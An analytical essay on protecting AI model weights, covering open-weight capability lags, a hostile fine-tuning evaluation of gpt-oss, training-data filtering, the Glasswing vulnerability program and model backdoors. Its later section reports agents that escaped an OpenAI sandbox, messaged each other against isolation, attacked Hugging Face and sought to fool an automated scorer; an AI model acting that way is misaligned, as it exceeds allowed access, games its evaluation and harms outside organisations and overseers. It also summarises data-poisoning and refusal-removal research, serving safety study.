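| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
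| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above a DeepSeek R1 system with browsing. It beat the expert baseline on the long written answers but remained below it at finding errors in protocols.

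The hacking results were weaker. Training improved scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. No model completed an attack on any of the five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which hacking practice did little to fix.

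An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. To estimate the effect, the team fitted the formula 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)) to the percentage of puzzles solved within *k* attempts. Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. Reaching 75% on the professional puzzles would take about 367 attempts per puzzle. That may be practical for someone using private machines to search public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

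OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision to release the weights. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was available.

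The comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because the team gave none of the rival open-weight models the same hostile training. But the team may have underestimated how dangerous the model is in absolute terms, because a later attacker could use better training data and tools. The team's training data was small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and its tools for running the model were fairly simple.

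### A baseline that rises with each release

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's test rests on "a moving target", because each released model becomes part of the comparison for the next one. Suppose the best published model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and developers may publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best one available. Ten releases could raise the top score to 70, and every one would pass. The total increase might be unacceptable even though no single developer added much.

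Wallace and colleagues give the same warning, saying that developers should also consider absolute risk so that a series of small steps doesn't bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. This is the best reply to the objection, because a fixed ceiling limits the total increase. With a ceiling of 60 in the example, the seventh three-point step would fail. OpenAI's first question served as such a ceiling, so gpt-oss did not qualify through the comparison alone.

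Defenders of the marginal test can also point out that the baseline rises whether or not a particular developer takes part. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had withheld its model, similar ability would soon have been public anyway.

The baseline has since risen considerably. The altered gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks unaided in 2025, while Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten runs in 2026. The networks were different, so the results don't measure exactly how much ability increased. Still, a developer repeating OpenAI's comparison in late 2026 would have had to beat much stronger models to show that its own model added anything.

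A ceiling works only for developers that adopt it and test honestly against it. Özcan and colleagues complain that OpenAI relied on its own framework, without outside oversight. OpenAI got outside help running the biology tests from SecureBio and feedback from METR, but it set the threshold and made the decision itself. Özcan and colleagues want a common standard with stricter conditions for more capable models.

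### Filtering what a model learns

Two models can have the same general ability but differ in their knowledge of weapons. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the published model lacks that knowledge, and an attacker has to add it through further training, not just remove the model's refusals. Such a model would be a poor substitute for a stolen one that was trained on the material.

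O'Brien and colleagues, at AISI and the research group EleutherAI, tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A variant used a small language model to keep harmless documents that the list alone would have removed from the later phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

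The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of relatively harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, but about as well on general tests. The team then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models still resisted this tampering, and withstood over ten times as much of it as the best safeguards added after training.

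That isn't much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied to it. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. This weakness may matter little for facts an attacker could look up, but it matters more if the model can combine scattered information in ways the attacker can't.

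OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that halving. A partial reduction evidently leaves enough for a capable model to learn from. This doesn't contradict the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who deliberately removed too much and tested smaller models on factual knowledge.

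Removing individual tokens from training data, rather than whole documents, may allow a stricter filter with less loss of useful knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medicine out of language models while preserving related biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared how well each predicted medical text. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model on this measure with one 7,000th of the training compute. Matching the largest document-filtered model took about one thirtieth.

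The largest token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is promising, but GLM-5.2 is over 400 times as large as the biggest model in the experiment. Medicine was also a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering would hinder someone trying to build a weapon.

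Filtering will probably help less against hacking than against biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to work best for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Hacking relies heavily on programming and carrying out long plans, which developers want their models to be able to do. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than expected as the company scaled up general post-training, which fits that view.

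A stolen model may also have been filtered. Rathi and Radford say that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could go further by training a model without dangerous knowledge and keeping that knowledge in a separate database for trusted users. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database.

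## How the length of the lag changes the value of protecting weights

A stolen model keeps its advantage over published ones only until someone publishes a model that can do the same things. Part of the value of protecting weights therefore depends on how long that takes, and a simple calculation shows how fast this part shrinks as open-weight models catch up. The numbers in the calculation are invented, except for two of the lags.

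### The arithmetic of a one-off theft

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights once and never gets back in. Let *H* be the harm the thief can do each month with abilities that no published model has. This advantage ends *L* months after the closed model's release, when an open-weight model matches it. Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, so let *U* be the months of internal use and *D* the months from the start of internal use to the theft. The thief then has *L* + *U* − *D* months of exclusive use left, and preventing the theft averts

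harm = *H* × (*L* + *U* − *D*).

If *D* is larger than *L* + *U*, the result is zero, because a published model has already caught up. The table assumes 10 units of harm a month and two months of internal use.

| Lag (*L*) | Theft after 1 month | Theft after 3 months | Theft after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 170 | 150 | 120 |
| 7 months | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 months | 50 | 30 | 0 |

The four- and seven-month lags are the ends of the range AISI measured for hacking in July 2026. The 16-month lag is hypothetical and much longer than any measured that year.

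Cutting the lag from 16 months to four reduces the harm averted by preventing a theft at three months from 150 units to 30. Preventing a theft at six months averts no harm under the shorter lag. With a short lag, most of the value comes from protecting a model in its first weeks, including those before anyone outside the company knows about it.

Whether a security measure is worth adopting depends on how much it lowers the chance of a theft. Suppose a measure costs the equivalent of 12 units of harm and makes a theft after three months 20 percentage points less likely. Its expected benefit is 30 units with a lag of 16 months, 12 with a lag of seven and 6 with a lag of four. The benefit exceeds the cost in the first case, equals it in the second and is half of it in the third. This counts only the harm that comes from being ahead of published models, and security has other benefits.

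The *L* in the formula is the forward-looking lag, which nobody knows at the time of the theft. After a sudden jump in ability, it can be much longer than the backward-looking lag that most studies report. Stealing a model earlier also gives the thief a longer head start, but sometimes with a weaker model. For example, Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, from the much stronger version that selected outsiders received in April 2026.

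### When the intruder stays

An intruder with lasting access to a developer's systems can steal each new model as it appears. Open-weight models may match the first stolen model after a few months, but by then the intruder has a better one, so the harm continues for as long as the intruder has access.

At 10 units a month, a persistent compromise that lasts two years does 240 units of harm whether the lag is 16 months or four, as long as new models arrive at least every *L* + *U* months. With a four-month lag and two months of internal use, that is every six months. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two months after Mythos Preview. If the developer took eight months between models, the intruder would be ahead for six months out of every eight, and the total would fall to 180.

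A constant *H* is a crude assumption, since a thief who is a year ahead can probably do more harm than one who is a month ahead. Suppose instead that each month's harm is one unit for every month of the thief's current lead. After a one-off theft, the lead starts at *L* + *U* − *D* months and shrinks by a month every month, so the total harm is (*L* + *U* − *D*)²/2. A persistent intruder keeps a lead of *L* + *U* months throughout the compromise. The table compares a one-off theft after three months with a two-year compromise. The two assumptions about harm use different units, so figures are comparable only under the same assumption.

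| Lag | One-off, constant harm | Two years, constant harm | One-off, harm grows with lead | Two years, harm grows with lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 150 | 240 | 112.5 | 432 |
| 7 months | 60 | 240 | 18 | 216 |
| 4 months | 30 | 240 | 4.5 | 144 |

When harm grows with the lead, shortening the lag from 16 months to four removes 96% of the harm from a one-off theft but only two thirds of the harm from a persistent compromise. Finding and removing intruders therefore becomes more important relative to preventing any single theft as open-weight models catch up.

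Staying inside is harder than stealing once, though, because the intruder has to move terabytes of data out for every new model, and each transfer gives the security team another chance to notice. The result depends heavily on how often an intruder could manage this, which is a guess.

### A dangerous ability inside the gap

Protecting a model's weights matters most when the model has crossed a capability threshold that the best published model hasn't. Harm doesn't rise smoothly with a model's general score, because a model that is slightly better at everything may give a criminal nothing new, while one that crosses a threshold may allow an attack that was impossible before.

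A shorter lag makes this less likely. If models cross a dangerous threshold on average once every two years, at random times, the chance that a gap of *G* months contains at least one is 1 − e^(−*G*/24). That comes to 49% for a gap of 16 months, 25% for seven and 15% for four. But once a particular threshold is known to lie inside the gap, the value of protecting weights depends on how long open-weight models will take to reach that ability, not on these averages.

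A model that is only modestly behind on average can still lack a particular dangerous ability. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to be four or five months behind the best closed models in general ability. According to Tom's Hardware, however, it never succeeded in an internal Anthropic test that requires a model to take full control of a running program. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored 0%, while Mythos succeeded in 6% of attempts.

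Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then scored 4% on the same test. Anthropic counted complete exploits in 50 of its 410 runs on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it had warned that such abilities would spread, but Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 could automate exploits at a level similar to Mythos.

In this case, the average overstated how far open-weight models lagged in building exploits. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's combined index of hacking benchmarks. The lag for building exploits was shorter. Axios reported Z.ai's announcement of the model on 14 August, a little over four months after Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with outsiders. A developer deciding how strongly to protect a model would learn more from tests of the specific ability it is worried about than from any average lag.

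### The preparation window in 2026

Defenders can use the same months as a preparation window, repairing weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with open-weight models. A theft ends this window early for anyone the thief attacks, and for everyone if the thief posts the files. Protecting weights preserves the window, but its value depends on what defenders do with the time.

Anthropic planned for such a window. It kept Mythos Preview from the public and on 7 April 2026 launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could search for flaws in important software. The roughly 50 partners included Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and large financial institutions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, and Epoch AI puts the usage credits on offer at up to $100 million. By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues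 considered the head start over, writing that comparable models "have now arrived". The window for building exploits therefore lasted between four and six months.

Officials had expected the lag to be short. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months.

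Organisations that maintain their own software used the time well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security fixes in all of April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

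Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the improvement equally to better models and to better techniques for steering them, running many at once and filtering out false alarms. Some of the improvement might therefore have been possible with models that were already available.

Public records show a large rise in disclosed flaws. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity entries that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, added to the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs). The monthly total peaked at about 490 before Mythos Preview was announced, then reached around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Some of the rise may reflect more searching rather than better models, and it can't all be attributed to Glasswing because OpenAI was also funding a search.

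### Finding flaws and fixing them

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on small teams of maintainers. By late May, Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and found 23,019 possible flaws. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of those the model rated serious and confirmed about nine in ten. Anthropic reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them by 22 May. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

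The backlog then grew. By 2 November, Anthropic listed 37,966 findings, and its public ledger marked only 217 as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September and recorded 15 more fixes. It also found 1,654 duplicates, which suggests that other people were finding the same flaws while the reports waited.

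Anthropic's own staff were one bottleneck. In October, the company said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk.

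This moved the work to people who were already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Curl is a hard test because its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools, so the results may be a poor guide to less carefully checked software.

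The ledger probably undercounts repairs. VulnCheck traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which Anthropic updates in occasional batches. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported on 30 November that maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%, compared with 4% of a nearly identical total four weeks earlier. Even on the higher figure, almost nine in ten reported flaws had no confirmed fix three months after GLM-5.3 appeared.

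VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs, and it treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could be low because the flaws never mattered much or because defenders fixed the important ones first. VulnCheck can also count only the attacks that somebody noticed.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much of the harm in practice comes from flaws that developers have fixed but users have not yet patched, and that the fix itself helps attackers find the flaw. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 built Firefox attacks from published fixes, and these attacks relied on the delay before users install a fix. However, iXBT reports in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) that the same approach failed on Chrome.

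Attackers in general have become faster. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack fell from almost two months in 2024 to 21.5 days in 2025, according to Zero Day Clock figures cited by IT Brief UK. By July 2026 it was minus eight hours, because many attacks now begin before disclosure. A few flaws that attackers had exploited for a long time before disclosure could pull the average below zero, and the figures don't establish how much of the change is due to AI.

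### How much another month helps

How much defenders gain from a longer window depends on how fast they fix flaws. Suppose they fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month, and a flaw takes *τ* months to fix on average. After *t* months, they have fixed 1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*) of the original flaws. The table compares a four-month window with a five-month one.

| Average time to fix a flaw | Share fixed after four months | Added by a fifth month |
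|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Over 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |
| Four months | 63% | 8% |
| Four years | 8% | 2% |

The fifth month helps most when repairs take about as long as the window itself. Very fast defenders hardly need it, and very slow ones can't do much with it. In 2026, Mozilla was close to the first row and many open-source projects were closer to the last. More maintainers would have helped those projects more than another month of secrecy.

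Slow repairs are still a poor reason to release a model early. If maintainers have fixed only a small share of the known flaws, a thief with a comparable model will find nearly all of them unrepaired. Protecting the weights then delays the harm but does little to reduce the eventual total. The delay has some value because people suffer less harm in the meantime, but it is worth less than a permanent repair.

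### Unix, cryptography and copied films

RAND's report predicted that protecting model weights would become more important as models improved. Muffett replied that it would become less important, citing past attempts to control the source code of Unix, to control cryptography, and to stop people from copying music and films. In his view, each was a long and pointless effort to contain something that was bound to spread.

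Linux arrived some twenty years after Unix, so *L* was around 240 months. Secrecy would have been extremely valuable if a stolen copy of Unix had been dangerous. But a student with a forbidden copy of the source code threatened hardly anyone, so *H* was close to zero and secrecy was pointless. AT&T also gave the code to universities, whereas the customers of a closed model never receive its weights.

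Cryptography is a better comparison for research ideas than for weights. A competent programmer can rebuild an encryption method from a published description, and a training method can spread in the same way. But nobody can write out a set of weights from a description, because the weights are the product of one training run.

Music and films are the closest parallel to model weights in one respect, because a single copy posted online can supply everyone, which is a serious reason not to rely on security forever. But the studios sold recordings to millions of people, any of whom could make that first copy. A closed developer can keep its weights on a limited number of machines and has a realistic chance of preventing the first leak for months, which is all the calculation requires.

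Muffett is more persuasive about speed. He notes that less than two years passed between the first leak of a major company's proprietary model and people running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 computers. The trend has continued, and jyn's personal essay on fixing software security describes the smaller Flash version of GLM-5.3 running at about 20 tokens a second on a graphics card that costs around $6,000. If useful attack abilities reach such machines within months, any plan that depends on keeping them scarce will work only briefly.

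### Adaptation instead of denial

More moderate critics accept that theft could do harm but think society should focus on adapting to widely available AI. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, bases this case on the Glasswing figures. It argues that the constraint has moved from finding flaws to checking the reports, designing fixes and getting them installed. Protecting a developer's weights does not make any of these three tasks easier.

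Aspen Digital also cites work by Niels Provos, a security researcher, as evidence that other models can reach frontier-level hacking ability with the right harness, the software that guides a model through a task. AISLE claimed in June that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests. AISLE is promoting its own product, but Mozilla's experience supports the general point. If a good harness can replace several months of model progress, the effective lag is shorter than comparisons of models suggest.

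Attackers already use public tools. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Defenders benefit too. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. On this view, the important contest is between attackers and defenders who both have open-weight models, and a closed laboratory's security has little effect on who wins.

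Much of this is a convincing case for spending more on repairs, but it is a weaker case for spending less on protecting weights, because adaptation takes time and a stolen model leaves less of it. Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws in April partly because few potential attackers had an equally capable model. The two efforts also rely mostly on different people, since developers' security engineers protect weights and volunteers maintain open-source libraries. Money for one could in principle pay for the other.

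Restricted access hurts defenders. One open-source security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to anticipate what attackers will soon be able to do, and he worried that limits on access would leave defenders less prepared. But his concern is about who may use a closed model, and a developer can widen that access while still guarding the weights, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June.

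### What would have to be true

The sceptical case depends on several assumptions, and the evidence for them varies.

| Assumption | The sceptic is right if | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Thefts usually happen more than *L* + *U* months after internal use begins | The lag in hacking is about four to seven months, but the usual timing of thefts is unknown |
| Type of theft | Intruders take one model and don't come back | Unknown |
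| Thresholds | The stolen model has no dangerous ability that published models lack | Wrong for building exploits between April and August |
| Monthly harm | A thief would do little that users of published models can't already do | Disputed |
| Effect of security | Protection fails against the thieves who matter | Experts disagree about leading states, less so about ordinary criminals |
| Use of the window | Defenders finish early or barely start | Mozilla was fast, many open-source projects were slow |

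Monthly harm is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI notes that some people doubted the danger of Mythos Preview because OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which scored similarly on many hacking benchmarks, without a catastrophe. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the April version of Mythos was considerably better at building exploits and GPT-5.5 came with safeguards that a thief could remove. The July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models chained at least three previously unknown flaws, showed what such models can do to a real company. But it involved no thief, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm a thief would choose to do.

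If a thief would do no extra harm, or if security never stops the relevant thieves, the calculated value of protecting weights is zero whatever the lag. The sceptic needs only one of these assumptions to hold. A short lag alone supports the sceptic's case only for one-off thefts that come late, because an intruder who stays moves on to the next model before the public catches up with the last one.

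The value of protecting a given set of weights can also change within a year. In April 2026, someone who stole Mythos Preview would have had about four months in which no published model could build exploits nearly as well. By October, stealing the same weights would have done little to help a thief build exploits, and the thief would have had more reason to look for the model's successors.

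## What a floor protects besides a lead in capability

If open-weight models matched every closed model on sale, a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing a closed one. Developers would still need to protect their unreleased models, research code and customers' data, and to keep intruders from tampering with the models that people use. They would also need to stop their own AI agents from attacking other people, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.

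### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started during training in May 2026, when agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared internal store of software packages. Some agents needed files they couldn't reach for their tasks, so they asked other agents for them. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet.

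In late June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' heavy use brought the store down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

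Over the following days, they collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's software to take over parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

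Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later, when its staff recovered stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's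 figures fit this explanation. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

METR focused its review on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's report, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the earlier warnings. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

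### Keeping agents in

A standard for protecting weights covers only part of what containing AI agents requires. Weight security and containment both need strict limits on outgoing connections, narrow access rights and a quick response to alerts. On 19 July, agents took control of a cluster inside OpenAI and obtained access tokens for the service that stores its secrets, which would also have helped someone trying to steal weights. But a cap on how fast data can leave a machine is meant to stop transfers of terabytes, and it would do little to stop an agent from attacking another company with short commands. Weight security also mostly assumes an outside adversary, whereas OpenAI had given these agents computers on the inside.

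Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists a model copying itself out among the risks that weight security reduces. It uses RAND's security levels for this purpose, while noting that RAND did not design them for it.

OpenAI has since barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or through other systems, and requires them to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It has also expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it built that monitor knowing what to look for.

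Containment still helps when a non-signatory is careless. If OpenAI contains its agents, Hugging Face is spared an attack by them, whatever other developers do. Agents that escaped from a non-signatory would be an additional danger, as would criminals who deliberately ran similar groups of agents on published models. OpenAI expects criminals to do this soon.

### Unreleased models and models without safeguards

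The agents that led the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few employees used. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. Someone who stole it could have gained a lead that would not show up in comparisons of public models.

Standards for weight security suit this case well, since the European code and the Seoul commitments both concentrate on unreleased weights. Keeping track of every copy is hard, however. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used this family of models and securing the weights. They then found another saved version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

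Developers also run models with safeguards switched off to test what the models can do, as OpenAI did in the ExploitGym tests. An intruder who reaches the test environment can use the unrestricted model without copying it. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to control who can run the model and monitor how employees use it. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now against misuse by its own staff.

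A non-signatory weakens this protection in the same way as it weakens the protection of released models, by publishing or losing something comparable.

### Research methods and code

Stolen weights lose their advantage as open-weight models improve, but training code, data and experimental results can help a thief build the next model. An intruder with persistent access would also see each new method as researchers developed it.

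Google's framework indirectly supports protecting this material. For models that have substantially accelerated AI research, it recommends security at about RAND's SL3. Google doesn't recommend a higher level partly because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. By the same reasoning, a thief who also took the software and methods behind those workflows would gain much more.

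Controls designed for weights work badly for algorithmic secrets because code is small and many people need to read it. At a limit of one megabyte a second, stealing weights would take days, but stealing 100 megabytes of code would take less than two minutes. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe methods for securing algorithmic secrets as significantly underdeveloped. For the filters that screen training data, they suggest dividing the work so that no team understands the whole system. They admit that this makes researchers less productive and concentrates power in the few people who see all of it.

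Non-signatories weaken this protection considerably. If three laboratories know a method, a spy only needs to get into the least secure one, and the method may also spread lawfully. Even when an equally capable open-weight model is available, there is still something to steal, because a developer can publish weights without publishing its training code or data.

### Customers' data

Customers give AI companies their source code, contracts and private messages. If someone steals these, the customers suffer the same harm whether or not an equally good model is free to download.

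OpenAI reported that the July incident did not affect its customers' data, but it did affect data belonging to Hugging Face's users. Agents copied rows from a private dataset into a public one and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. On 17 July, OpenAI, itself a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

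Access controls and monitoring protect both weights and customers' data, but a register of model copies or an encrypted weights file doesn't protect stored conversations. Stored conversations need their own encryption, access rules and limits on how long the company keeps them. A breach at a non-signatory exposes that company's customers but not a signatory's, unless both companies rely on the same supplier.

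### Tampering with a model that millions use

An intruder may want to change a model rather than copy it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular phrase or situation. For example, a coding model might write insecure software only for government projects. The damage depends on how many people rely on the altered model, so an equally good model elsewhere doesn't reduce it. The stakes are growing as models take on more important work, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists military targeting and the development of new models among their current uses.

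Planting a simple backdoor in a language model takes little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A hundred documents did not reliably plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The models produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The largest model learned the backdoor even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

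If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant about 250,000 to get 250 through, which a government could probably do. But Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, which is much easier than training them to write subtly insecure code, and leading models are far larger than the ones they tested. The researchers also found that further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor.

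Attackers can attempt this without entering a developer's systems, by publishing text that the developer might collect. Access controls don't prevent this. Evidence of harm from such attacks is mixed. Banerjee reports that xAI's Grok 4 would drop its safeguards when prompted with the name of a well-known jailbreaker, whose posts were common in its training data. This was apparently an accident. He found no good evidence that Russia's Pravda network, roughly 150 websites whose articles are designed for AI web crawlers, has changed what models learn in training.

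Other forms of tampering usually require inside access. An attacker can poison the private data used in the later stages of training, or replace a finished model with an altered copy. Vetting staff and restricting access help against both, but limits on outgoing data don't, because neither attack requires taking data out. The developer also needs tamper-resistant records of its training data, signed copies of approved weights, and regular checks that the model being served matches the approved one.

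Some security standards already address tampering in part. Google's framework covers unauthorised changes to weights as well as theft, and lists checking training data for signs of tampering as a possible measure. Banerjee and Aarne point out that integrity has no equivalent of RAND's security levels, although the draft SL5 standard addresses sabotage.

Banerjee is unsure how dangerous ordinary backdoors are, because one that affects all American software would probably show up in testing and one that needs an obscure phrase would reach few targets. He worries more about secret loyalties, in which a model covertly works for someone across many situations, but thinks current models aren't capable enough to scheme in this way. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* presents the danger as closer, reporting that people can already train basic secret loyalties into open-weight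 models and hide them from auditors who can only question the model.

Tampering at a non-signatory developer mainly harms that developer's users, but it can spread to another developer that builds on the altered model or trains on its outputs. In one of the forms of spread that are hardest to detect, a model picks up a trait from another model's text that seems unrelated to the trait. Banerjee notes that this happens only when both models come from the same base model, so developers who build on a tampered open-weight model are most exposed.

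### What companies would do without a pledge

A company has its own reasons to take many of these precautions, so a pledge to take those adds little. Stolen research helps its competitors, and leaked conversations drive customers away. OpenAI, for example, limited METR's report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property.

The pledge matters when other people bear most of the loss. Suppose a security measure costs 10 units and lowers the chance of an incident by 10 percentage points. If the incident would cost the company 150 units and everyone else 50, the company expects to save 15 and buys the measure even without a pledge. If the incident would cost the company 50 units and everyone else 150, the company expects to save only 5 and doesn't buy the measure, although the total expected saving is still 20.

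The table applies this reasoning to each case. Its last column is a rough judgement, not a measurement.

| What goes wrong | Who bears most of the loss | What a shared pledge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of customers' data | The company and its customers | Little, where privacy law and reputation already matter |
| Theft of research methods | The company, unless the thief builds something dangerous | Some |
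| Tampering | Users and people who depend on their work | More, since buyers can rarely detect it |
| Theft of an unreleased or unrestricted model | Victims of its misuse | Much, if no similar model is public |
| Escape of agents under test | Other organisations | Much |

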